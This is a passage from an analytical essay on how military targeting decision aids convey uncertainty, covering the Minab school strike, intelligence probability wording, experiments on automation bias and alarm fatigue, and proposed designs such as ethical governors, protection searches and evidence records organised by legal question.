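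The UN mission that the Human Rights Council created in 2022 to investigate Iran published its findings on the strike in September. In the same report, the mission accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity, so it would be hard to dismiss it as a supporter of Tehran. In paragraph 126, which Opinio Juris reproduces, the mission finds "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was an American war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack that caused civilian casualties or damage. It notes that it had neither an American reply to its requests for information nor full disclosure of the Pentagon's inquiry.

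The mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence". In the passages that Anzalone quotes, it concluded that the United States "acted wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness". A reckless person is aware of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway, whereas a negligent person fails to notice a risk they should have noticed.

Orenstein had reached a different conclusion in Just Security six months earlier, arguing that a failure to take all reasonable steps to verify the building's status would break the duty in Article 57, separately from any breach of distinction. But a war crime under the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. Nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school, so a mistake based on old database entries "falls well short" of that standard. Orenstein considered a military charge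 of dereliction of duty more realistic because it can rest on negligence, though prosecutors would still have to tie the failure to a particular person.

The mission and Orenstein differ partly because they addressed different questions. The mission made a finding about a state, on a standard of reasonable grounds, while Orenstein asked whether a court could convict an individual. An organisation can hold information that none of its decision-makers has read, as the 2019 note illustrates, and a criminal court would not normally treat a commander as knowing something just because it is in his government's files.

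They also disagree about law. The Rome Statute has no separate crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, so the mission's finding needs support from customary law, where lawyers dispute whether recklessness is enough. An indiscriminate attack is also defined as one not directed at a specific military objective, and a critic can reply that the planners did have a specific objective in mind, a naval building, and were wrong about it. The Opinio Juris article calls the mission's war crimes analysis unconvincing, even though its author has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes in the conflict.

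The evidence had also changed since Orenstein wrote in March, because CNN later reported that commanders had bypassed warnings. Orenstein had expected a charge of command responsibility to fail "absent evidence that commanders were specifically warned of the misclassification", so it matters what the warnings said. A commander who sees an alert that an entry is overdue for review learns that the entry may be wrong, but not that the building is a school. If CNN's account is accurate, approving many old entries unchecked could plausibly be called reckless, which was not plausible on the facts known in March. It remains unproven that anyone who approved the strike knew this building was a school.

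The case for a breach of the duty to verify is much stronger. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded in March that the duty had been breached, based only on the reported use of outdated intelligence. The mission and Orenstein both treat verification as the central failure, and later reports of an unread note and bypassed alerts make it harder to argue that no further verification was feasible.

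### Missing, unseen and overridden warnings

An aid can fail to convey doubt in several ways, and Minab seems to have involved at least three at different times.

| Failure | What happened at Minab, on the reported facts | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing warning: nobody has recorded the doubt | The building became a school by 2016, but the first reported note dates from 2019 | Regular fresh looks at old sites, or software that compares entries with new images |
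| Unseen warning: somebody recorded it where the decision-makers do not look | The analyst's note was in a tool with no link to the target database | Attaching every note about a site to its target entry |
| Overridden warning: decision-makers see it and proceed | Senior commanders bypassed alerts about old intelligence | More time, fewer targets, or different rules about who may proceed and on what grounds |

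The unseen note is the failure that a better display could most plausibly have corrected. It is hard to imagine an officer approving the strike if the screen had shown "analyst reported in 2019 that this site has changed" beside a recent photograph of a playground. The fix is also ordinary engineering and requires no advance in AI. Each place only needs a common identifier, so that a note about it appears wherever the place appears.

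The overridden alerts suggest that stating uncertainty may not be enough, since the strike went ahead with the doubt on display. This may have been partly because the alert was too general. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 entries carry the same "overdue" alert, and that 100 sites have changed use, all of them among the 800. The alert then raises the chance that an entry is wrong from 10 per cent to only 12.5 per cent. A commander who has dismissed several hundred identical alerts will have little reason to stop at the next one. By contrast, if analysts who report a change are right nine times in ten, a note from one of them raises the chance to 90 per cent.

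But the same figures make the decision to proceed look worse across the whole list. A 12.5 per cent doubt may seem tolerable for one target, but anyone who approves all 800 should expect to attack about 100 places that are no longer what the database calls them. An aid that displayed only one target at a time would not show that total, even if every alert was accurate and visible. A commander deciding whether to skip reviewing an entire list needs to see the expected number of mistakes in it.

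Some designers would go further and make old entries expire, or block approval until someone has rechecked them. Either measure would have made a difference at Minab only if it had been harder to bypass than the alerts the commanders bypassed.

CNN reported that the alerts appeared in the platform where staff develop targets, but the officers who matched weapons to targets worked in Maven. If a commander dismissed an alert in the first system and the entry reached Maven without it, those officers would have had no warning. To prevent that, the entry would have to keep the alert after approval, with the name of whoever dismissed it and the reason given. An officer who read "last verified before 2016, review waived for expediency" could at least have asked for a photograph.

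## What people do with stated uncertainty: the experiments

Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike, which raises the question of when a stated doubt changes what people do. Researchers have tested parts of that question on officials, clinicians and members of the public, but the participants mostly judged statistics, aircraft or medical images rather than whether an attack would be lawful. The oldest evidence comes from intelligence agencies, which have debated how analysts should express uncertainty since the 1950s.

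### Words that stand for odds

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official then asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

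Kent proposed tying five expressions to numbers, from "almost certain" at about 93 per cent to "almost certainly not" at about 7 per cent. Colleagues whom he called "poets" objected that many readers would miss the precision, and Kent admitted they had a point. David Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms. Presidents could misread such terms too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30 per cent, according to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, but they wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", and he thought the odds were favourable.

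Kent also separated what a camera records from what an analyst concludes. His imaginary briefing officer reports a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which is close to plain fact. The officer adds that it is "almost certainly a military airfield", a judgment based on the aircraft and buildings there. A typical targeting aid attaches its number to the first kind of statement, but whether an attack is lawful depends on the second.

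### Likelihood and confidence in the evidence

*Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), contains the current American rules. It comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The directive gives each expression of likelihood a range of probabilities.

| Expression | Probability |
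|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, the 0.97 score for the truck at the warehouse means "almost certain", and the 0.54 score for the whole account of the truck and building means "roughly even chance".

ICD 203 separates likelihood, which concerns the event, from confidence, which concerns the basis for the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts might assign the same likelihood to a truck they followed from a rocket store and to one they judged only by the road it is on, but with very different confidence levels. To avoid confusion, they must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. They should also name the causes of uncertainty, including how current the information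 is, and the signs that would change their judgment.

A paper from the US National Intelligence University, completed in 2019 and released in 2024, found that confidence levels had worked badly. Agencies disagreed about what the levels meant, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The paper calls it nonsensical to say, for example, that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow but that the analyst has low confidence in that judgment. This criticism is fair for claims of near certainty, which weak evidence can seldom justify. But when a 90 per cent estimate about a truck is based only on the road it is on, a low confidence rating is a useful warning.

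Voss notes that American military operations and intelligence staffs use different terms for certainty, and that people rarely discuss how an analyst's assessment becomes a commander's "reasonably certain" identification. A commander may be surprised that "likely" can mean a 55 per cent chance.

### How readers interpret the same word

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public eight statements from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. One group saw only words. Other groups could open a table of each word's official range, hover over a word to see its range, or read the range in brackets beside it. On average, participants' ranges overlapped the official ones by 32 per cent with words alone and 66 per cent with brackets.

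In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) objected that this measure gave people lower scores for being precise. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–75 per cent is entirely within the official range of 55–80, yet scores only 60 per cent. Mandel and Irwin rescored the answers by how much of each reader's range fell within the official one. Agreement rose to 51 per cent for words alone, about 60 for the linked table or the hover text, and 82 for brackets. Brackets had a clear advantage on both measures.

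Readers understood "unlikely" worst. If a file describes civilians as "unlikely" to be inside a building, the official meaning allows up to a 45 per cent chance that they are there. Agencies could change the official ranges to match ordinary usage. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) found that readers understood word lists based on such usage better than the official American and British ones.

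These findings should apply fairly well to targeting, because an officer reading a target file also has to interpret a sentence. But the experiments tested only whether people understood the wording, and an officer who correctly reads "likely" as 55–80 per cent may still approve the strike.

### Numbers and the decision to act

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested how 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers, made decisions. The officials read invented scenarios in which analysts expressed probabilities either in words or as percentages. They then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information.

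The clearest result came from 199 officials who read about a hostage rescue. Average support for the rescue was 5.33 when the uncertainty was stated in words and 4.52 when it was stated in numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Both differences are about half a standard deviation. One plausible reason is that "65 per cent" makes the other 35 per cent harder to overlook than "likely" does.

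The other 208 officials also read about a drone strike, which is closer to the use of a targeting aid. Numbers had no detectable effect on their support for the strike. Average support changed by 0.08 points, well within chance. Among 1,458 members of the public, support for the same strike fell by 0.35 points. The experiment could have missed a real effect because the group of officials was small, but it gives little reason to expect that replacing "likely" with "65 per cent" would make officers much more careful about drone strikes. More caution is also not always better, because a lawful target may escape.

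Numbers had a different effect on people who produced the estimates themselves. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues found that expressing their estimates as percentages made participants more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate.

Probability words can also sound like advice. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities conveyed implicit recommendations more clearly than probability information, while numbers did the opposite. An officer might therefore read "very likely military" as a suggestion to attack. Mandel, Tran and colleagues, in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, found that people calculated better with single probabilities than with words, but no better with ranges such as 0.70 to 0.80 than with words. Few users given three ranges for the warehouse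 would combine them correctly in their heads.

### Ranges, caveats and trust

Organisations often fear that they will lose their audience's trust if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this, one of them on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure for British unemployment, India's tiger population or global warming. Some saw only the figure, others also saw a numerical range, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

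| Version | Average trust in the number | Difference from the figure alone, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | – |
| With a range | 4.31 | 0.17, not statistically significant |
| With a verbal caveat | 3.51 | 0.75 |

A follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, again found that unquantified caveats reduced trust in the information more than ranges did.

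Ranges do little damage to trust, which is good for a statistics office but worrying in a targeting aid, where trust ought to fall when the evidence is poor. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range and found almost no effect on how uncertain readers thought the number was. Without context, readers may not know whether a range is wide. An officer who sees an estimate of "5 to 40 people" in a building might treat it much like "15 to 25". A general caveat would not solve this, because it reduces trust in good and bad estimates alike.

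### Officials' own probabilities

In the warehouse example, people supplied two of the three probabilities. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) measured how accurate such judgments are, using 63,130 assessments from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Nearly all the assessments were on military, political and economic questions. When officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true 57 per cent of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

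Friedman scored accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better. Someone who says 0.9 scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. If 57 per cent of such statements are true, the average is

0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 ≈ 0.35.

Giving every statement a probability of 0.57 would have scored about 0.25. The officials could tell more likely statements from less likely ones but gave probabilities too close to 0 or 1, which shows that overconfidence can waste knowledge.

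A randomly chosen group first spent about two minutes reading about earlier officials' overconfidence. Their average score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better). The improvement was real but modest, and both groups did worse than someone who answered 50 per cent to every question, who would have scored 0.250.

The officials were also biased towards believing whatever statement they were shown. Friedman gave some of them a claim and others its opposite, so the two average probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but they added up to 110. Similarly, an analyst asked how likely a building is to be military might answer 60 per cent, while a colleague asked how likely it is to be civilian might answer 50.

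These were quick survey answers, and careful analysis can be underconfident instead, as in a study Friedman cites of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. Still, staff who prepare targets under time pressure may be more like the survey respondents than the Canadian analysts. If the warehouse probabilities of 0.80 and 0.70 should both have been 0.60, the combined figure falls from 0.54 to about 0.35.

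### Confidence from a machine

In 2020 the computer scientists Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy tested whether showing a model's confidence score helps people who receive its advice. Participants predicted people's incomes from census data. They appropriately followed the model more when its score was high and less when it was low, but their final decisions did not become more accurate. A person needs information that the model lacks to correct a doubtful prediction. An officer who sees a low score for "truck" can look at the image again, but a low score for "member of an armed group" is of little use without separate evidence about the man.

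Language models can express doubt in words. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, along with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and answered more accurately themselves. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated how accurate language models were, and that longer explanations raised users' confidence even when the answers were no better. A fluent target summary could have the same effect. In both experiments the researchers could look up the right answers.

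### Sets of possible answers

An aid can list every plausible label instead of showing one label and a score. Conformal prediction is a method for building such lists so that they include the true label at a chosen rate, called the coverage.

Suppose a model divides its score among four labels: civilian truck, military truck, ambulance and bus. Its developers want 90 per cent coverage. They run it on 99 images whose true labels they know, record each true label's score, and rank these scores from highest to lowest. The 90th is 0.15, so the aid will list every label that scores at least 0.15. A new image scores 0.55 for civilian truck, 0.30 for military truck, 0.10 for ambulance and 0.05 for bus. The aid displays "civilian truck or military truck". It might display one label for a clearer image and all four for a blurred one.

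The method works because the new image's true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, if the image comes from the same source as the other 99. The label therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being in the top 90 and appearing on the list.

That guarantee is an average across all vehicles, so the vehicle in the new image may be an ambulance even though the aid left out that label. If 50 of 1,000 vehicles are ambulances, the aid could omit the true label for all 50 and for 50 other vehicles and still achieve 90 per cent coverage. Developers can set a separate cut-off for each class, but they need enough images of ambulances to do so. The guarantee also fails if the war changes what vehicles look like.

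In a randomised trial published in 2024, Jesse Cresswell and colleagues found that people given conformal lists were more accurate than those given fixed-length lists with the same coverage. The varying length seems to have helped, perhaps because a long list is an obvious sign of doubt. But the method needs examples with known answers, which an armed force can assemble much more easily for "truck" than for "lawful target".

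### Declining to answer

An aid can also abstain. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as another look, answering has an expected loss of 20(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of being right, and looking again has a loss of 1. The aid should therefore answer only when *p* is above 0.95.

Abstention makes the remaining answers more reliable. Suppose a model would make 100 mistakes in 1,000 images, but abstains on 300 images, including 70 it would have got wrong. It then makes 30 mistakes in 700 answers, so its error rate falls from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent. People must judge the other 300 images, and what the aid tells them affects how well they do. In 2022 Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues reported an experiment with wildlife images in which people did better when they were told that the model had deferred to them but were not shown its guess. An aid that displays "uncertain, possibly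 military" might lose part of this benefit because it shows the officer the guess.

A model abstains based only on its uncertainty about the question it was built to answer. An image recognition model that identifies a truck with high confidence will still label it a truck even if nobody knows who owns it. To abstain over legal status, the aid would need a rule about missing evidence, such as giving no answer when nobody has checked a building's use within a year.

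### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Some people never look at the other evidence, while others see it and trust the machine anyway. A better display is more likely to help the first group. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines cases involving Tesla cars, airliners, and US Army and Navy air defence. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile's tracking and identification systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The units involved favoured the automated settings.

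*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes those accidents and reports an experiment on a similar task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they made ten identifications, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice from a supposed human analyst or AI algorithm and could change their answer.

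Some participants read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others that testing and training were still going on. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct, so the description was unrelated to its accuracy. Participants still switched more often after advice from the adviser described as well tested. With that description they followed the human most, but with the weaker one they followed the AI more than the human.

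People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little training might therefore make users rely on an aid more.

Switching answers was not necessarily a mistake. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen to advice. They switched in 23 per cent of all advised rounds, including those where the advice matched their first answer. If it matched about half the time, they switched in nearly half of the rounds where it disagreed.

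Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute for the junior personnel who would do this work. That is plausible for a new task with simple rules, but less so for a crew with months of training and friends in the area. The experiment also expressed "confidence" as a sentence about testing. Participants never saw a score such as 0.97, so the result is evidence about how a system's reputation affects its users.

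Advice can reduce the total number of errors and still cause some. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, but automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining errors. At those rates, 1,000 diagnoses would include 128 errors without AI and 36 with it, of which perhaps 17 would come from trusting the AI. The same calculation for a targeting aid requires knowing how often its users were right before they had it.

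BrainFacts reports that in a separate experiment on hiring, showing users ratings on several factors instead of one overall score helped, but reminding them that they were responsible for the final decision did not. Armed forces often answer concerns about targeting aids by pointing out that a commander remains responsible. The experiment suggests that responsibility alone may not make the commander check more carefully.

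There is still little evidence from recent AI at work. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, note that most earlier reviews examined traditional computer aids.

### Answering before seeing the advice

One proposed remedy is to make users commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Everyone in the aircraft experiment did this, so that experiment cannot show whether the order mattered. In a better test in 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to choose ingredients that would reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion and some had to request it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. But participants liked them least, and a unit under pressure may switch off a feature its members dislike.

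An officer can judge a target before seeing the aid's recommendation only if there is separate evidence to examine. When the aid has nominated the target, the officer already knows its answer, because the file would not otherwise be on the screen. A fair test would mix in files that the aid had rejected, without telling the officer which were which. This would take more staff time than the 20-second reviews reportedly carried out in Gaza allowed.

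The method also fails when the person and the machine make the same mistake. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl gives the example of a system that treats a disabled civilian's unusual walk as a threat. An officer with the same assumption would reach the same answer alone, and the aid would appear to confirm it. Greipl doubts that time limits and similar restrictions on users are enough, because designers build such assumptions into the system much earlier.

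### Alarm fatigue

People who receive many false or unimportant warnings start to ignore them, which is called alarm fatigue. Medicine has the most experience with it. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Many of these overrides were justified, for example because the patient had already taken the drug combination safely for years, but clinicians who override alerts by habit can also miss important ones.

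In a 1995 laboratory experiment, James Bliss and colleagues found that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. This works badly when people can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose an aid gives 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are genuine. An officer who investigates 100 alerts at random will find about ten of the genuine ones, and investigating 200 will find only about 20. If the aid instead ranks the alerts by how strong the evidence of a change is, checking the top 100 might find most of the genuine ones.

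Alarm fatigue may partly explain why alerts were bypassed before the strikes on Iran, but better alerts would not have helped if the commanders put speed first.

### Why legal status is hard to calibrate

Every method for checking a model's confidence requires somebody to find out afterwards whether the model was right. A researcher can look up an aircraft's owner or a patient's final diagnosis. A target's legal status is harder to establish, because an attack may destroy the evidence, and if the commander holds fire, there may never be an investigation. The attacker also runs many of the investigations that take place. After the strike at Barisha, the official finding remained that the dead men were combatants, so a developer who treated official findings as the right answers would count that strike as a success.

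Suppose an aid reports 90 per cent confidence for each of 1,000 targets and is right about 900. If independent reviewers misjudge one case in ten at random, their answers will match 810 of the aid's correct answers and ten of its wrong ones. The aid will seem to be right 82 per cent of the time and look overconfident. If the reviewers instead make no random errors but use the same outdated database as the aid, and that database caused 80 of the aid's 100 mistakes, they will repeat those 80. The aid will then seem to be right 98 per cent of the time. Reviewers need different sources from the aid's for their check to be a useful test of its accuracy.

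Small samples make this harder. With 100 checked cases, an observed accuracy of 90 per cent has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, and a force that wants separate results for warehouses, vehicles and homes needs 100 checked cases of each.

A decision aid's probabilities can be calibrated for some parts of legal status, such as whether a building was in military use on a certain day. Once an armed force controls the area, it could send people to check a random sample of sites. Inspections can't establish whether paying an armed group's salaries makes someone a lawful target, because that is a question of law. Labels from a panel of lawyers would not settle it either, given how much experts disagreed about proportionality.

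### How much of this applies to targeting

| Claim | Evidence | Standing for targeting aids |
|---|---|---|
| Readers understand a probability word better with its range beside it | Wintle and colleagues, confirmed by Mandel and Irwin | Well supported |
| Officials' quick probability judgments are overconfident | 63,130 assessments by 1,894 officials | Well supported for intuition, less so for careful analysis |
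| People follow advice more when told that its source is well tested | About 9,000 adults identifying aircraft | Well supported for the public, weakly for trained crews |
| Percentages make officials more cautious | Clear for a hostage rescue, no detectable effect for a drone strike | Weakly supported |
| Conformal lists, abstention or deciding first improve decisions | Civilian tasks with known answers | Weakly supported |
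| Showing doubt about legal status prevents unlawful attacks | None of these experiments measured it | Untested here |

An armed force could test the last claim without attacking anyone by giving old target files to officers and lawyers who had not seen them. It would choose files for which reliable evidence later established who was present and what they were doing. One group would see only the object class and score, while the other would also see the unresolved questions and the date of the last check. Researchers would count how often each group approved attacks on protected people or objects and how often it rejected lawful targets. They would need both counts because a display that made officers reject every target would produce no errors of the first kind.

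## What an aid should output: four proposals compared

A trial with old target files could compare at least four kinds of display. An observation-only aid reports what its sensors found and leaves every legal inference to people. A verdict aid calculates whether an attack would be lawful, or blocks the attack. A protection search looks only for signs that a target is protected, such as a red cross or the address of a school, and can halt a nomination. An evidence record sorts the available evidence by legal question and gives no overall score.

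Researchers have published designs for the verdict aid and the protection search, though mainly for robots and weapons. The versions of the other two described here are syntheses made for this comparison.

### Reporting only observations

The main argument for an observation-only aid comes from the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which states that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and that a computer's output must not replace that decision. An aid that only reports observations would follow this principle strictly, but the ICRC itself accepts more. It does not object to commanders using computer estimates of civilian casualties as one source, and it suggests tools that alert forces to nearby civilians.

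At the warehouse, such an aid might report "truck, parked 40 minutes, three people carrying sacks". Testers can check each part of this against the video. Developers would also not need to label people as "operatives", so they could not build a mistaken legal category into the model the way Lavender's developers reportedly did.

Someone still has to choose what an aid that reports only observations looks for. If its class list has no entry for ambulances, it will report an ambulance as a minivan. It also shows nothing about what nobody has observed, so a hurried officer may fill the gap with an assumption. In Kabul, people drew the wrong conclusion from containers they had really seen, and this kind of aid would still have allowed that mistake.

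### Computing a legal answer

Around 2009, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype "ethical governor" for an armed robot and ran it in a simulator. For each attack that the robot's other software proposes, the governor checks whether the robot's certainty about the target's class, such as combatant or noncombatant, exceeds a threshold that people set before the mission. It then compares the attack with a list of prohibitions from the law and the rules of engagement, and blocks the attack if it matches any of them. The rules for the mission must also require the attack. Finally, the governor searches for the weapon and firing position that would cause the least civilian harm. When it blocks an attack, it reports the reason to the operator.

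Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, divide the work into modules, with a separate one for each legal test. For every option, meaning a combination of target, weapon and method, the software predicts the possible results and calculates an expected value:

expected value = Σ (probability of each result × value of that result).

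If an attack has an 80 per cent chance of gaining an advantage worth 10 and otherwise gains nothing, its expected military advantage is 8. The software calculates expected civilian welfare in the same way. It then discards every option that fails a test and ranks the rest by military advantage. A commander could also delegate only one test, using the relevant module as a "proportionality adviser". The module would then be a decision aid, and the commander would remain responsible for the attack.

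Both designs assume most of what was in doubt in Kabul and Minab. Arkin's team called accurate recognition of targets a major assumption. Zurek and colleagues assume that a function has already removed unlawful targets from the list. They expect that it will soon be feasible for such a function to tell military aircraft from civilian ones, but accept that identifying civilians who take a direct part in hostilities is much harder. Their proportionality test also needs a coefficient that separates excessive from acceptable harm, the number that the experts in the earlier experiment could not supply. If the function that removes unlawful targets makes a mistake, every later module works from that mistake. The ICRC warns that errors can cascade in this way when several aids contribute to one decision.

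The published proportionality test shows how easily a verdict could hide a mistake. An attack passes if its expected military advantage is no greater than the coefficient times the civilian value, which the paper defines so that it falls as harm rises. Suppose two attacks cause the same harm, with a coefficient of 1 and a civilian value of 5. The attack with an advantage of 4 passes, and the one with an advantage of 6 fails. This is presumably a slip, because the paper describes the legal rule correctly in words. A user who saw only "pass" or "fail" would have little chance of noticing it.

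But an auditor could find it by reading the formula, which is a strength of the approach. Zurek and colleagues want explicit rules for the legal tests so that people can inspect them, and would limit less transparent machine learning to tasks such as recognition and prediction. They leave out the weighing of arguments for and against, which keeps the tests simple and fast.

A verdict aid that can only veto attacks is safer than one that also approves them, since a mistaken veto stops an attack rather than permitting one. But after several hundred nominations without a veto, officers may start to treat the absence of a veto as approval.

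Some companies advertise legal knowledge in their products. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up's chatbot, supposedly trained on military doctrine and the law of armed conflict, that would help users choose a munition. The Intercept reported in 2024 that the chatbot's advertisement contained "worthless" advice on airstrikes. The advertisement is not evidence that any armed force has let software draft the legal grounds for a real strike.

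### Searching for signs of protection

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) consider Arkin's governor too ambitious, because reasoning about everything the law permits is prone to error. They propose "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, which deals only with what is forbidden. A weapon with MinAI would abort an ordered strike if it recognised an unexpected protective emblem, protected site or sign of surrender. Its makers could also load the locations of schools, hospitals and religious sites. MinAI would never choose a target, and it would log each intervention for later review.

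The same search could run on nominations before anyone approves them, when there is more time to investigate a match. The ICRC likewise suggests that armed forces develop tools to recognise protective emblems and signals.

An enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is illegal, that checking such sites with the Red Cross would expose some fakes, and that MinAI reacts only to *unexpected* signs. People who had already investigated a false emblem could therefore proceed with the attack. However, if a target file wrongly records that a real clinic has lost its protection, the weapon would treat the emblem on its roof as expected and would not abort.

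Image recognition has its own weaknesses. One research team altered stop signs so that a model classified them as speed limit signs every time, but another team found that software designed to detect objects in a whole scene still recognised the altered signs. Galliott and Scholz conclude that it is hard to imagine a trick that works from every angle and in all light, but that the question needs more research.

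The more serious limit is that most civilians and civilian buildings carry no sign of protection. Suppose a list of 1,000 nominations contains 20 schools and clinics, 100 ordinary homes that are not lawful targets, and 880 lawful targets. A search finds 80 per cent of the schools and clinics and wrongly halts 5 per cent of everything else.

| | Nominated | Halted | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools and clinics | 20 | 16 | 4 |
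| Ordinary homes | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Lawful targets | 880 | 44 | 836 |

The search is worthwhile because it saves 16 of the 20 schools and clinics and requires only 65 second looks. But 99 of the original 120 unlawful attacks would remain. The search could also do harm if officers took it as proof that the other 935 nominations were safe to attack. In a 2020 follow-up, *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military*, Galliott and Scholz list complacency among the possible consequences of MinAI.

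### Organising the evidence by legal question

An evidence record uses the same separate legal tests as a verdict aid, but people decide the answers. Under each test, it lists the evidence for and against, with its source and date. It also includes the arguments on each side that Zurek and colleagues left out for speed.

The record would suit a stricter reading of the duty to verify. *Combat Code Compliance* (Afina, 2024), a doctoral thesis on developing AI for targeting, argues for a legal obligation to identify targets positively. Under such an obligation, a lack of evidence that a building is civilian would never count as evidence that it is military, and an empty cell in the record would be a reason to keep looking.

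The record has no overall score because an attack must meet every legal requirement, and strong evidence on one cannot make up for weak evidence on another. If an aid rated four requirements at 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.20, the average would be 0.79, even though one requirement probably fails. Showing the ratings separately can also mislead, because several high ratings can multiply to a much lower chance that every requirement is met, as they did at the warehouse. The screen should therefore show the requirement with the lowest rating first.

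### A clinic that used to be a barracks

An invented case shows how the record would work. An armed group used a two-storey building in a town as a barracks until at least March 2024. On the night of 8 June 2026, a drone films men unloading long crates there, and an analyst nominates the building as a target. An officer opens the file on 10 June.

| Legal question | Evidence for an attack | Evidence against | Last checked | Rival explanation |
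|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the building in military use now? | Database entry "barracks"; a fighter's call on 6 June about sleeping "at the old barracks"; the crates | On the health ministry's list of clinics since January; patients arriving by day | Entry: March 2024. Patients and crates: 8 June | Residents still use the old name and the fighter is a patient; the crates hold stretchers |
| Has it lost its protection as a medical unit? | An armed man at the door | A red crescent on the roof | Man: 8 June. Roof: 2 May | The man is guarding the clinic |
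| Has the clinic had a warning and time to comply? | None | No warning on file | 10 June | Another unit filed a warning elsewhere |
| Would an attack bring a definite military advantage? | An analyst's guess that 20 fighters sleep there | Nobody has counted any fighters | 10 June | The group left in 2024 |
| Would the civilian harm be excessive? | None | 10 to 45 people inside by day; no count at night | 8 June | Some of those inside are fighters |
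| Would another attack cause less harm? | None | Nobody has looked for one | Never | – |

The armed man is weaker evidence than he seems that the clinic has lost its protection, because Additional Protocol I allows a civilian clinic to have guards and allows its staff to carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. Even if fighters misuse the clinic, it loses its protection only after a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, has been ignored.

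The aid abstains on three of the six questions. It gives no answer on military advantage because no observation supports the guess about 20 fighters. It also gives no answer on whether a less harmful attack is possible, because nobody has looked for one. On civilian harm, it lacks a night count, which more video could supply. It also flags a legal dispute that more video could not settle, about whether wounded fighters count as incidental harm when an attacker judges proportionality. The ICRC argues that they do, while the United States has taken the view that they do not.

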